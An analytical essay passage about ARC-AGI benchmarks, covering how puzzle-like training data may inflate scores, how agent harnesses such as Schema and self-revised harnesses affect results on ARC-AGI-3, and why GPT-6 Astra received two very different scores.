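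In 2024, test-time training raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5%. In 2025, the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, and a team from NVIDIA won with 24%. The team combined test-time training with many synthetic puzzles and used a model with only 4 billion parameters. These systems learned much more than the 2020 winner did, but people still designed them for this kind of puzzle.

General reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then overtook the specialised systems. In December 2024, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That score can't be compared fairly with those of the competition winners, because the competition strictly limits computation, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* points out. OpenAI had also included public ARC puzzles in o3's training data. But general models that answer without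 reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even after years of increases in model size and data. The reasoning therefore seems to have mattered a lot.

### Filling the space with similar puzzles

The foundation doubts that reasoning models got their high scores on the first two tests purely by adapting to new puzzles. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a company can have a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. The company can then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeat the process. With millions of such puzzles, the training data would include close matches for nearly every hidden puzzle, so the model would hardly need to adapt.

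*ARC-AGI-3* gives one piece of evidence that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

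Gemini's knowledge of the ARC-AGI colour code is good evidence that its training data contained a lot about ARC-AGI, but much weaker evidence that anyone trained it on millions of similar puzzles. The colour code appears in public code and articles, so a model could have learned it from the web. A better test would present equally difficult rules in an unfamiliar format, perhaps with hexagonal cells, and measure how far the score falls.

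The dense-sampling argument describes one way to do what the hopeful LessWrong commenter had in mind. A developer who can generate examples from the target region and check the answers can bring that region into the training distribution, so the model doesn't need to extrapolate far. This is much harder when nobody can describe the region beforehand or no program can check the answers.

A model trained this way may still have learned something general, as Raventós and colleagues' transformers did once they were trained on varied enough regression problems. Dense sampling is therefore a reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't show that the model's ability is narrow. The foundation responded by making its next set of hidden tasks deliberately different from the public ones.

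### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the rules of one game, BP35. The left key moves the player one cell left unless a solid block is in the way. Clicking a green support removes it. When gravity points upwards, the player rises if the cell above is free. Someone who clicks a support above the player might therefore see the support vanish and the player rise, and would have to work out two rules from one event.

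The researchers asked people to think aloud as they played. One BP35 player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when the object didn't behave like one. People compared a game to something outside it in 26% of their 144 successful runs, and language models did so in 22% of their 119. One model understood the game FT09 by comparing it to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

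Players can often guess at a game's rules from things they already know. The designers try to limit this by avoiding similarities with existing games. They also check that their games differ from each other. They consider two games too similar if they find one program that solves both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and share few of the public games' mechanics, so training on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles. The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it.

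### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each level it completes, the agent gets

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first attempt. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%, and official tests stop there. An agent that beats people can get slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap.

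Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An agent that completes only the first three levels, with twice as many actions as people, gets

25% × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 10%.

An agent that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score about 7%. The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the hidden games. Newer models did no better in the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

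Only actions inside the game count towards the score, so an agent can reason at any length or run any number of simulations between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation, which matters when comparing harnesses.

### Harnesses built for these games

In the first official tests on ARC-AGI-3, models got a short prompt, no tools, and no harness designed for the games. The foundation wanted to measure the models' general ability, not the human insight that went into a harness. It expected that specialised harnesses could raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 without improving anything else.

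Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they had access to only three of the public games. A team from Duke University let the model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves. Their harness completed all three games with about as many actions as people needed. When the foundation later tried it on the other public games, the results varied widely. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the score on BP35 stayed at 0.0%.

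*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. This seems too strong, since the Duke team's harness carried over to TR87, which wasn't one of the three games the team worked with, though nobody could rely on it to do so. The result also shows that Opus 4.6 could have solved TR87 if it had managed its records better.

Later harnesses did much better on the public games. In Schema, a harness by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), the model writes a program that predicts how the picture will change after each action. The harness replays every recorded move and reports any that the program gets wrong, so the model can correct it. The model then searches inside the program for a good sequence of actions, which uses no moves in the real game. The harness carries out this plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

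Stopping early matters because a wrong assumption can waste many moves. In the game LS20, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the final check, the model treated the stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Schema, up from 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool. Schema also raised weaker models' scores. Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of Schema separately with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

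| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Program not checked against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Notes in ordinary language instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

Schema contains no rules for particular games. Zeng and colleagues also used it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. In MazeBench, a large three-dimensional maze, Astra collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the same number of actions.

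I would call Schema a targeted heuristic, though a fairly broad one. It suits worlds with exact, repeatable rules, where a program can check every prediction. It would be much less useful for negotiating with a customer, who may react differently to the same offer on another day. Its assumptions, like the equations of motion in a weather model, describe the process that produces the cases. This helps explain why it works across quite different games.

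However, Zeng and colleagues' main results for ARC-AGI-3 come only from public games. Developers can study these games while they improve a harness, and the games may have been in a model's training data. The ARC Prize 2026 competition, whose results are due on 4 December 2026, should provide better evidence because it tests purpose-built systems on hidden games. But ARC Prize limits computation in its competitions, so a low winning score wouldn't show that the same ideas fail with the strongest models.

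### One agent in three environments

A harness can help with games without being designed for them. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested one agent, built on Codex, with the same code and prompts in three environments: the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a set of labyrinths called AGI Maze, and a set of practical computer tasks called Terminal-Bench.

Rodionov then changed one instruction. Instead of continuing until it had completed the task, the model was to stop and report back whenever it met a problem or became unsure. No person read these reports. A simple script reminded the model of its goal, suggested rereading the description of the environment if necessary, and told it to continue.

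Rodionov's instruction to stop when unsure raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. In AGI Maze, which Rodionov hadn't used to develop the instruction, scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling. A heuristic this general can therefore help in an environment it wasn't developed for, though ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze are both kinds of game.

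Rodionov also compared this agent with one specialised for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorts its records by level and attempt, must keep a written description of how the game works, and uses a script to handle restarts. It gets no extra information about the games. The general agent could have organised its work the same way, but it had to come up with the idea itself.

Rodionov tested one of these differences by giving the general agent a script that restarts a level after the player loses. The agent already had instructions to do this, so the script added no knowledge.

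| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With the new instruction | With scripted restarts as well | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The script closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the improved general agent and the specialised one. Evidently, a model can fail to apply a rule reliably even when it has the rule available.

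It is less clear whether better models make specialised harnesses unnecessary. The specialised agent's lead over the original general agent fell from 26 points with the weakest configuration to 8 with the strongest. But with the strongest configuration, the general agent had only about 10 points left to gain, and the specialised agent gained 79% of them, compared with 35% with the weakest. By that measure, specialisation became more useful as the model improved.

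Some of the advantage may come from extra computation. By a measure based on token prices, the specialised agent cost nearly seven times as much as the general one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as much with Sol at maximum effort. Rodionov can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of more reasoning.

In another experiment, each agent solved seven tutorial labyrinths before the one that counted. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores but raised those of Sol at extra-high effort. People who design a curriculum for a model therefore can't assume that relevant practice will improve its performance.

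### Harnesses that models write for themselves

If models can write good harnesses for themselves, a developer doesn't need to foresee what each new task will require. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* by having models build a harness for ARC-AGI-3. Each model's harness played five development games, and the model could use the results to revise its code twice. They then scored every version on 20 other games. They repeated this 27 times, with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

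The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 points on the others. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the true average effect could be zero. Scores on the other games rose in 15 cases and fell in 12. In one case, changes to how the harness handled memory and limited actions raised the score from 29% to 54%. In another, the model made its harness much cheaper to run, and the score fell from 44% to 22%.

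The models could have kept an earlier version unchanged but never did. Lehmann and Vahdati found that choosing the version with the best score on the development games would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.5 points. Part of the problem was therefore that the models didn't detect when a revision had made things worse.

The 20 other games were hidden from the process that revised the harness, but they were also public, so models may have seen them in training. This makes the small gain more striking, but the results don't show how well the harnesses would do on games that are new to the model.

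Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found even less transfer on Terminal-Bench. Three models revised a harness using 45 tasks, and the researchers chose the best version using 10 more. On the remaining 34 tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after revision. When the researchers used all the tasks for both revision and testing, five attempts with the original harness solved more tasks than five attempts during which the model also revised it.

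By contrast, models scored much higher when they could change the harness for the game they were currently playing. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3% when it could revise its approach but not its harness, and 77.5% when it could also rewrite its memory, instructions and tools as it played. The average for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, rose from 21.1% to 38.2%, and its score on the game TR87 rose from 11.8% to 100%.

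These results partly support both LessWrong commenters. The sceptic was right that hacks made for one set of tasks often don't help with another. But this matters less when a model can write new hacks for each task, as the coding agents did for Brainfuck. Lehmann and Vahdati's study suggests that this ability is improving quickly, since the harnesses that GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6% and 97.6%.

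### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from how the harness handles Astra's earlier reasoning.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a company designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue.

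| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

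Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The Standard harness can also understate what a model can do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving Sol the same two features. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests.

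The Provider Adapter seems to be a general method in the sense that matters here. Keeping earlier reasoning and compressing a long conversation should help with a month of accounts as well as with a game, and neither feature contains anything about grids or hidden rules. People often discover general improvements while working on one problem, so the features aren't specific to games just because OpenAI wrote about them only after being puzzled by Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. The adapter is specific to one company's models, which makes it less suitable for comparing models but doesn't make it a targeted heuristic.

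Astra also learned from less experience than people needed. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient for longer. Astra also developed its own heuristics. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and its planned moves. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote separate programs for finding its way through a maze, fighting and predicting guards' movements.

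These scores count strongly against the claim that language models can't learn rules they haven't seen before. They also cast doubt on the foundation's argument in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only in domains that their training covers and that provide exact feedback. OpenAI might have trained Astra on many games resembling the public ones, which could explain the scores. That explanation is less convincing for the hidden games, because their designers gave them different mechanics, but they still share a grid and controls with the public games.

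A different format would be a better test of whether Astra's ability is general. The foundation says Astra isn't necessarily artificial general intelligence, because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and clear goals. Liu and colleagues suggest games that contradict familiar expectations or have delayed effects. If Astra did well on such games with the same harness and without training on similar ones, it would be much harder to attribute its success to dense sampling or to a harness that happened to suit the test.
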